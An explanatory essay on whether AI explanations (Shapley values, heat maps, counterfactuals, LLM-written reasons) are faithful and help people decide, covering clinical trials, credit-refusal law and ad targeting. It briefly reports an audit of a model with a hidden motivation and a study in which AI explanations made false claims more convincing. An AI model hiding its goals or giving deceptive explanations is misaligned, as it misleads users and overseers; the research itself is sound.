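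When American lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the main reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a version of Shapley values. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet the applicant could lower her score most by fixing either of the two problems the notice leaves out. And if the lender had recorded her credit use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

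The notice would accurately describe how Shapley values divide the score, but it would be a poor guide to correcting that score. Choosing by the effect of changing one input doesn't always work either. If the penalty applied when an applicant had *either* problem, an applicant with both would gain nothing by fixing one, so neither would appear to matter. A company that reports a high faithfulness score should therefore also report which measure it used and why that measure suits the explanation's readers.

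### A fault found in COVID-19 models

Despite these problems, heat maps have helped expose serious faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained networks to recognize the disease in chest x-rays. DeGrave and colleagues examined such diagnostic networks using heat maps and a second technique, networks that generate altered images. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) summarizes their finding that the diagnostic networks had learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease, and classified most images based on areas outside the lungs. Those areas include markings that hospitals add to their x-rays, which can indicate where an image came from but not whether the patient's lungs are infected.

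Another team had also noticed that a model trained on public images did worse on private ones, as one would expect if it had learned the peculiarities of the public collections. The heat maps suggested a likely reason. They didn't need to be accurate about every pixel, since a network that diagnoses a lung disease mostly from outside the lungs is clearly doing something wrong. In much the same way, LIME exposed the model that judged posts about religion by their message headers.

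An explanation is harder to interpret when it points to something sensible. Suppose a heat map shows that a network relies on a certain shadow in the lungs. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this doesn't establish that the shadow is part of how the disease works, however accurate the network and however faithful the explanation. Accuracy means that the network's predictions match what happens to patients, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the network. Neither shows that the network reaches its answer in the way the disease produces its effects. The shadow could be worth investigating, but a doctor would need evidence from medicine to confirm that it matters.

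### Can explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

A developer checking a new model usually doesn't know whether it has a fault, or what the fault is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations under these conditions by planting faults. Using x-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a slight background blur to every training image in one category. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same mark to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that category. A sound network had to stay below 10 percent on this test for every mark.

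When the researchers knew which mark to look for and had images containing it, attributions could reveal that a network relied on the tag or the stripes. They were less effective for the blur, which is hard to see even in the original photo. They also marked the tag as important in networks that did not use it.

The results were worse when the researchers pretended not to know about the mark. A developer who doesn't know about it might look only at ordinary images that lack it. On these, a faulty network can behave just like a sound one, so even a perfectly faithful heat map may show nothing unusual. None of the methods they tested could reliably detect this kind of fault.

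They then ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at a network that identified dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. Some saw heat maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible faults. Among those without a warning, no kind of explanation effectively helped them detect the faults. Among those with a warning, only one method worked, and only for visible marks. That method tests how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has chosen in advance, such as stripes.

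Published successes can give too favorable an impression of explanation methods. In the example of the wolves and the snow, Ribeiro and his colleagues had planted the fault and knew where to look. In other cases, attributions revealed something researchers had apparently not expected, such as a question classifier's reliance on the name "charles". But nobody knows how many faults people missed while using the same methods, because a fault that nobody finds doesn't get published.

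*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unsuspected faults. It proposes a score for comparing how well methods of any type do this. However, even when a method produces different explanations for faulty and sound networks, a person may not be able to tell which is which. A developer also usually has no sound copy of the network to compare with.

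### Planted faults, blind tests and error rates

Extending this kind of experiment would be the best way to find out how well explanations reveal faults. One team would plant faults in some of a large set of models. A second team would investigate the models without knowing which had faults or what the faults were. Some investigators would use explanations and others would have only the models' outputs, since people can sometimes spot a fault without an explanation. The faults should include some that are hard to see, like the blurred background, and some that arise from combinations of inputs, like the one in *f*. The investigators should also say beforehand what they take each explanation to mean, so that nobody can choose the most favorable measure of faithfulness afterward.

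The results should include how many faults the investigators missed and how often they reported a fault in a sound model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and a method flags 80 percent of these and 20 percent of the sound ones. It would flag 40 faulty models and 190 sound ones, so only about 17 percent of its warnings would be correct. That might be good enough for a developer who can follow up each warning with a few hundred queries, but not for a court.

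Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motivation came close to this design. But the researchers had told the auditors that the model was misaligned, so the results don't show how often they would have wrongly reported a hidden motivation in a model without one.

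## Do explanations help people decide better?

In the experiments with planted faults, people judged a whole model. A doctor or loan officer usually has to decide whether to follow a single prediction. DARPA hoped that explanations would help with this decision. The argument is that people who can see the model's reasons will rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

A test of this claim has to count right and wrong predictions separately. For a yes-or-no decision, her accuracy is

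$$ar+(1-a)(1-w)$$

where *a* is the share of predictions that are right, *r* is the share of right predictions she follows, and *w* is the share of wrong predictions she follows. Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time, and she follows 80 percent of its right predictions and 60 percent of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is then 72 percent. If an explanation makes her follow both kinds 10 points more often, her accuracy rises to 78 percent, although she now catches only 30 percent of the model's errors instead of 40. She would have done better still, at 80 percent, by following the model blindly.

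*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations used models much more accurate than the people they were helping. In one of these studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87 percent of the time. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people follow the model more often will raise their accuracy.

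### Apartment prices, reviews and logic questions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some could see the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs, while others saw only which inputs it used.

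People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. This also happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had one.

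The formula probably distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note that the layout was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the formula nearly disappeared. The evidence on large errors comes from only two odd apartments, but it weakens the case for readable models, because a formula is a completely faithful explanation and people still missed what was wrong.

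Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

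On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the model was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, better than either alone. When they also saw highlights from LIME, they were right 88 percent of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out.

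Highlights chosen by a person did no better than LIME's, so poor explanations don't account for this result. The researchers also showed people the evidence for both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended. But someone who doubts a wrong answer to a logic question still has to find the right one, and people's accuracy didn't improve significantly.

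### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical models to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such review protects patients. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest x-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

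Each clinician saw some cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the x-rays. Their accuracy without a model was 73 percent, and it changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

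According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bone, which shows a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Researchers looking for faults in the COVID-19 models had treated highlights outside the lungs as a warning, but some of the clinicians saw similar highlights and still diagnosed pneumonia.

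The heat maps may have helped a little with the biased model, by an estimated 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit of 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3 points lost. The trial shows that a hospital can't rely on heat maps to protect the first patients affected by a biased model. Because each clinician saw only three biased cases, it doesn't show whether they would have learned to distrust the model after months of use.

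### Newer trials, and explanations written by language models

Readers have to interpret a heat map themselves, but a language model can explain a prediction in plain sentences. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

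Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only predictions. In an unplanned analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong. About 30 percent of people who saw predictions alone or neutral explanations were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23 percent of those who read persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models. They didn't test these on people, but found the text similar enough that they didn't expect very different results.

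Other studies are more favorable. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 people without medical training classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct. The result shows that explanations can persuade people to accept good advice, but not whether they help people reject bad advice.

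Medical studies have found mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In some of the studies, clinicians trusted a system less after it had explained incorrect advice, as supporters of explanation hope. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

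These results fit a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. Marusich and colleagues cite it as showing that people given an explanation often decide no better than people given only the prediction. The newer work gives more reason to think that explanations help on some tasks, but it doesn't show that they generally let people tell when a model is wrong.

### Explanations as persuasion

An explanation is also an argument for accepting the model's answer, so it may persuade people even when the answer is false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. In the study, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and then rated them again. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some people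 saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. People who said they knew a lot about the subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the conclusion didn't follow from the reason given, so readers were paying some attention to the logic.

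Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence because they had not preregistered the comparison. If people already lean toward the truth, an honest explanation can't change their ratings as much. The researchers also mislabeled at least one trivia item, marking the claim that a plane's black box is black as true, although flight recorders are orange. The figures above come from the headlines, not the trivia items.

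Explanations can influence people without false claims, too. In Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, 529 people stated their preferences for instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna and then chose one of four recommendations. Two of the four always had a green attribute, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. A language model wrote an explanation for each recommendation. For the green options, the researchers varied what the explanation said about the attribute:

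| What the explanation said | Chose a green option |
|---|---|
| Nothing about it | 51% |
| That the product had it | 54% |
| What good it would do, such as reducing landfill waste | 69% |
| That other customers had chosen the product for it | 67% |

Explanations that plainly stated the attribute made almost no difference to what people chose, although people rated them as more useful than explanations that left it out. Describing the attribute's benefits, or saying that others had chosen the product for it, changed many people's choices and made choosing feel easier.

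Halimeh and colleagues checked the green claims against the product data and found that the data supported 99.2 percent of the explanations. That check can't show whether other customers really chose a coffee for its packaging. The explanations also mixed how the system came to recommend an item with why the customer might like it, a distinction the researchers draw when discussing earlier work. A shopper can therefore learn something true about the coffee but very little about how the recommender works.

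How persuasive an explanation sounds is a poor guide to how much it influences people. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people relied on the model most after reading neutral explanations, while extremely persuasive ones slowed them down without significantly increasing reliance. Readers who watch for exaggerated language may therefore miss the explanations that influence them most.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

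Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments gave people little reason to check the explanation, or no easy way to. Checking takes effort, and Danry and colleagues cite research showing that people often don't think about an explanation's content unless something forces them to. Danry and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance.

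A simple calculation shows when checking makes sense. Suppose that a wrong decision costs *L* minutes to put right later, and that checking the explanation takes *c* minutes and catches a share *q* of the model's errors. Leaving aside the time needed to correct an error once she has caught it, a person gains by checking instead of accepting the answer if

$$c<(1-a)\,q\,L$$

People may have good reason to check a model's answers less as the model improves. If a mistake wastes an hour and checking catches 80 percent of errors, checking is worth up to 4.8 minutes per answer when the model is right 90 percent of the time, but less than half a minute when it is right 99 percent of the time. Checking must also take less time than solving the problem from scratch, or the explanation saves no work.

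Some explanations meet these conditions easily. If a model classifies a contract as allowing early termination and highlights clause 14, a lawyer can read that clause much faster than the whole contract. The radiology task may have been similar, since participants had the full text of the report. A heat map of an x-ray is much harder to use. A clinician can quickly see that it highlights bone, but she must still diagnose the patient herself.

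The book review results from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues offer some indirect support. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw its reasons were about 5 percent more accurate than people who saw only its confidence, the opposite of the result for beer reviews and logic questions. People found most of the model's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. The experiment did not vary how much effort checking took, though, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

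Martens and colleagues argue that an explanation must also suit what the person is trying to do. In one of their invented examples, a rejected loan applicant receives a list of the 100 most important inputs, when she only needs to know that another $200 of income would have been enough. In another, a credit officer can't make sense of 20 SHAP values, so he ignores a model that would have improved his decisions. In a third, a judge reads that a defendant's unstable employment and criminal record mattered most to a model and throws out a plea agreement, even though the model had predicted a low risk. The last two examples illustrate how a bad explanation can also make people ignore good predictions.

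*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. For the apartments, a short note about the unusual layout was more useful than the formula. For the beer reviews, a confidence score did as well as any explanation.

### Measuring decisions instead of trust

Many studies ask people how much they trust or understand a system, which is easier than measuring how well they decide. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, for instance, people who considered their AI system more explainable also reported understanding it better. The researchers acknowledge that all their measures were self-reported and can't show cause and effect.

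People's opinions of explanations and models can differ from how they act on them. The shoppers gave better ratings to explanations that had almost no effect on their choices. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the readable two-input model than in the eight-input black box, but they followed both models' predictions equally closely.

A better trial would randomly assign people to work alone, with the model's prediction, with the prediction and its confidence, or with the prediction, its confidence and an explanation. Participants should be people who will use the system, and they should be about as good at the task as the model. The researchers should record how long each decision takes and report participants' accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

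A trial of whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes would have to be large, because a good model makes few of them. To detect a fall from 40 to 30 percent in how often people follow wrong predictions, researchers would need about 350 decisions on wrong predictions in each group, by the usual statistical standards. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, that means about 7,000 decisions per group, and more if each person makes several. Researchers would need fewer decisions if they included extra errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, but people who see a model fail often may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The most convincing evidence would therefore come from using the explanations in some randomly chosen hospitals or offices and not in others, and comparing the decisions over several months.

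## Can an explanation be trusted when its giver has a stake in it?

In most experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, researchers chose the explanations and gained nothing if participants believed them. But a lender that refuses someone credit writes the explanation itself, and it wants to avoid lawsuits and keep its model secret. It also usually chooses the explanation method, the baseline and the wording.

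### One refusal with several true reasons

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every €50 of monthly income and two for every year at their current address, and takes off five for every late payment. It lends to anyone with at least 50 points. A woman who earns €2,000 a month, moved a year ago and has made one late payment gets 37, so the lender refuses her.

This model is readable, but the lender still has to decide which input to call the main reason. It could compare her points on each input with other people's average, which for a weighted sum gives the same numbers as SHAP:

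| Input | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, people who barely qualified | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 48 | 8 | 49 | 9 |
| Years at address | 2 | 12 | **10** | 4 | 2 |
| Late payments | −5 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

Compared with all applicants, a woman who applied for a loan lost the most points because of her short time at her address. Compared with people who barely qualified, she lost the most because of her income and the least because of her address. Both calculations are correct, but a lender that didn't want to defend penalizing people for moving would have a reason to prefer the second.

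With counterfactual explanations, the lender can also choose which explanation to give. The applicant would have qualified with €650 more a month, with 6.5 more years at her address, or with no late payment and €400 more a month.

Real models offer many more explanations to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs.

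### The case against explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone's interests align, from adversarial ones, where they conflict. A developer looking for faults is in a cooperative context. A bank refusing a customer who may contest the decision is in an adversarial one, and gains nothing by revealing a weakness in its model.

They argue that a customer can use an explanation to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true. But a complicated model, in their view, has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can pick whichever plausible reason suits it. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the data used for comparison and even the model. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet SHAP could give different explanations even where the models agreed.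 On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

An outside examiner can't easily prove that any of these choices was wrong. Even checking that an explanation is consistent with the model requires querying the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone with that access should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. They conclude that if society won't allow operators any discretion, it has to forbid black boxes and require interpretable models, though they knew of no research on how well interpretable models work when the operator is adversarial.

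The argument is strongest where no rule specifies what the explanation must report. "You would have qualified with €650 more a month" is true or false regardless of who says it. If a law required lenders to report the smallest change in each input that would, by itself, have reversed the decision, they would lose most of their choice over method and baseline. But they could still choose the model, and for a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that reversed one model's decision also reversed another's.

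The advice to ignore explanations also suits an examiner better than an applicant. If the lender put someone else's late payment on the record of the woman with 37 points, a stated reason gives her something to dispute. It also commits the lender to a claim that a court can later check.

Without such a check, an explanation is poor evidence that a decision was fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that researchers have made biased models appear fair when examined with explanation tools.

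### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a computer alone can make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person affected explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

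Wachter and her colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice recognized one in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The score still fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, although the phone company made the final decision. A 2023 ruling treats a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

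Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. The Austrian court worried that without a way to check, companies could simply send false information.

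The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, even if the model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. For a credit profile, a court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

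The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as grounds for refusing access. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see.

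A company that describes a procedure it did not apply breaks this rule, but the recipient may never find out. CK had an unusually good reason for suspicion because the explanation she received contradicted the refusal. The ruling does not entitle every applicant to the expert's full list or specify which changes in the data a company must report. The law may also change, as a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

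### Article 86 and its uncertain starting date

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, so it may not help someone refused by a loan officer who considered a score along with other evidence. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. It gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

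The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect.

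It is unclear whether anyone can use the right under Article 86 yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the right's starting date as August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that did not change Article 86. It also left the Act's general starting date of August 2 in place, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows.

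However, they postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the listed uses, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is one of those uses. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 is in force but that no credit model counts as high-risk yet.

Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU AI Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps its old model without significant design changes might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

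### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, automatically or on request. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender must state the principal reasons, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Lenders generally list no more than four reasons, often chosen from a set of standard phrases.

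The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons by several methods, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The table above shows both comparisons, so if the lender listed two reasons, it could lawfully include the woman's short time at her address or leave it out.

### What the woman with 37 points would receive

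Suppose the same refusal happened under each set of rules, with dollars in place of euros in the United States. These are examples of what a lender might send:

| Rule | Possible explanation | Which "why" it answers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | "We used your income, time at your address and payment record. With €650 more a month, you would have qualified." | The input question, and part of the mechanism question |
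| AI Act, Article 86 | "Our system calculated a score, and a loan officer relied on it. The main elements were your income and time at your address." | The input question, and how the lender used the output |
| Regulation B | "Insufficient income. Late payment." | The input question |

The GDPR explanation is the most useful for getting a loan next time because it shows how much more income she would need. The American notice might still lead her to discover that the late payment was not hers. Neither includes the fact that each year at an address is worth two points, though a lender could explain this simple formula in a sentence.

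None of the three explanations answers the training question or the objective question. She doesn't learn why the model counts staying at one address in an applicant's favor, or whether its training data included many people like her. She may learn that the lender was assessing her credit, but not whether it set the cutoff at 50 to prevent defaults or to make the most profit.

### Explanations that serve some groups less well

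Even an honest lender may give some groups worse explanations than others. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group, such as race or gender. The model approves both, so a comparison of approval rates shows nothing wrong. But it penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They propose the condition

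$$P(E\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a)=P(E\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b)$$

Here *E* is the explanation, *X*<sub>rel</sub> is the set of inputs relevant to the task, and *A* is the person's group. People who are alike in every relevant respect should be equally likely to get any given explanation. Someone still has to decide which inputs are relevant, and a lender and a recent immigrant may disagree about whether the length of time a person has lived at an address should count.

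Popoola and Sheppard also report that explanations tend to be of lower quality for demographic minorities. An overall figure can hide this. If a simple copy of a model matches it 97 percent of the time for a group that makes up 90 percent of applicants, but only 70 percent of the time for everyone else, the overall match is 94.3 percent, even though the smaller group gets wrong explanations ten times as often. Equally accurate explanations may also be less useful to one group if its members find them harder to understand or act on, and Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing measure captures this.

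Attributions can also divide responsibility between a protected trait and a proxy, an input correlated with it. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men work part-time. The model subtracts 10 points for part-time work and does not use gender. The average applicant loses 5 points, so a woman who works part-time scores 5 points below average.

SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee defined it, averages over people who share the known inputs. It attributes 3.5 of those points to part-time work and 1.5 to gender, although the model never uses gender. If the model instead took off 10 points for being a woman and ignored part-time work, SHAP under the same definition would attribute only 3.5 points to gender and 1.5 to part-time work.

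The usual simplification treats the inputs as independent and attributes all 5 points to whichever input the model uses. That better answers the input question, but the model can still affect men and women differently when gender gets a zero. Under the part-time penalty, women lose an average of 8 points and men lose 2.

### Letting an independent party recompute the explanation

The best way to check whether a lender's explanations are true is to have an independent examiner with access to the model recompute them. The lender would keep the version of the model it used, each applicant's inputs and every explanation it sent. A regulator would decide beforehand what the explanations must report and which baseline to use. The examiner would then draw a random sample of refusals, check that the model reproduces the recorded scores, recompute the explanations and compare them with those the lender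 sent.

If 300 randomly chosen letters contained no false explanations, the examiner could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. But a group that made up a tenth of the refusals would receive only about 30 of those letters, and even if none of the 30 contained a false explanation, the group's true rate could still be just under 10 percent. The examiner should sample each group separately and also test the model directly for unequal treatment.

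European authorities already have some of the powers they would need to recompute explanations. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, and the CJEU ruling prevents a company from withholding it as a trade secret. The amended AI Act helps bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about AI systems, though documents alone would not let them rerun a model. None of these provisions requires anyone to recompute explanations routinely.

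An examiner who recomputed a lender's reasons would catch false ones. But if the lender had compared several equally accurate models and chosen the one whose reasons were easiest to defend, the examiner would also need to see the rejected models to detect it.

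## What explanations reveal about ad and feed targeting

An explanation of one part of an ad-targeting system can be true and still leave out the reason someone saw a particular advertisement. When a lender refuses someone a loan, one company has made the decision, and she can ask it why. When she sees an advertisement for a loan on Facebook, the result depends on the lender's instructions, the platform's predictions and what every other advertiser was willing to pay to reach her at that moment. The platform's predictions also keep changing as people respond.

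### How an advertisement reaches a screen

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) divides Facebook's ad targeting into three parts. First, Facebook infers each person's characteristics from their likes, clicks and browsing. Second, the advertiser chooses an audience, for example by age, location and interests, or by uploading a list of its customers' phone numbers. Third, whenever Facebook can show someone an ad, it gathers the ads whose audience includes that person and holds an auction.

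The highest bid doesn't always win. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Facebook's owner, Meta, ranks the competing advertisements by

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta bids for them.

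Suppose the woman in the earlier loan example, who browses late at night and has searched for help with debt, has an estimated action rate of 0.55 for the loan advertisement. If the lender bids $2 and the advertisement has a quality score of 0.10, its total value is 1.20. A shoe shop that bids $4, with an action rate of 0.20 and the same quality score, gets 0.90, so she sees the loan advertisement. If the shop raises its bid to $6, its total value rises to 1.30 and she sees the shoe advertisement instead. Even a perfect SHAP explanation of the 0.55 would be the same in both cases.

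Platforms also track how different users respond to ads and steer later ads toward people like those who responded, as *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes. Suppose the lender asked only for adults in her city, and people who had searched for help with debt clicked more often than others. Their estimated action rates would rise, and the loan ad would win more auctions for their attention. This could happen without anyone at the lender or the platform choosing to target people in debt.

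Feeds work in much the same way, but without bids. The platform retrieves candidate posts, predicts how the person will react to each one, and ranks them. Companies tune these feeds to increase outcomes such as visit length or engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### Why Mary Poppins did not make the list

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, show how misleading it can be to examine one part of such a sequence. They built a film recommender with nine retrieval methods, each of which nominated up to 200 films for a user. The system merged the nine lists by giving each film the score

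$$s(i)=\sum_{r}\frac{w_r}{b+\text{rank}_r(i)}$$

where *w*<sub>r</sub> is the weight of method *r*, rank<sub>r</sub>(*i*) is the film's position on that method's list, and *b* is a constant. A film gets nothing from a method that did not nominate it. The 200 films with the highest scores went to a neural network, which ranked them again and displayed the top ten.

For one real user's viewing history, seven methods selected *Mary Poppins* as a candidate, but the network ranked it 15th. An explanation of the network might show why it ranked other films higher, but not how those films were selected as candidates.

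Li and colleagues then asked whether a method called SimpleX-I2I, which had not nominated *Mary Poppins*, was partly responsible for its absence. Switching off this method alone left the film out of the top ten, as did switching off three other methods together. When they switched off all four, the film rose to sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been adding to the scores of competing films, and when it stopped, *Mary Poppins* made it into the 200 that reached the network.

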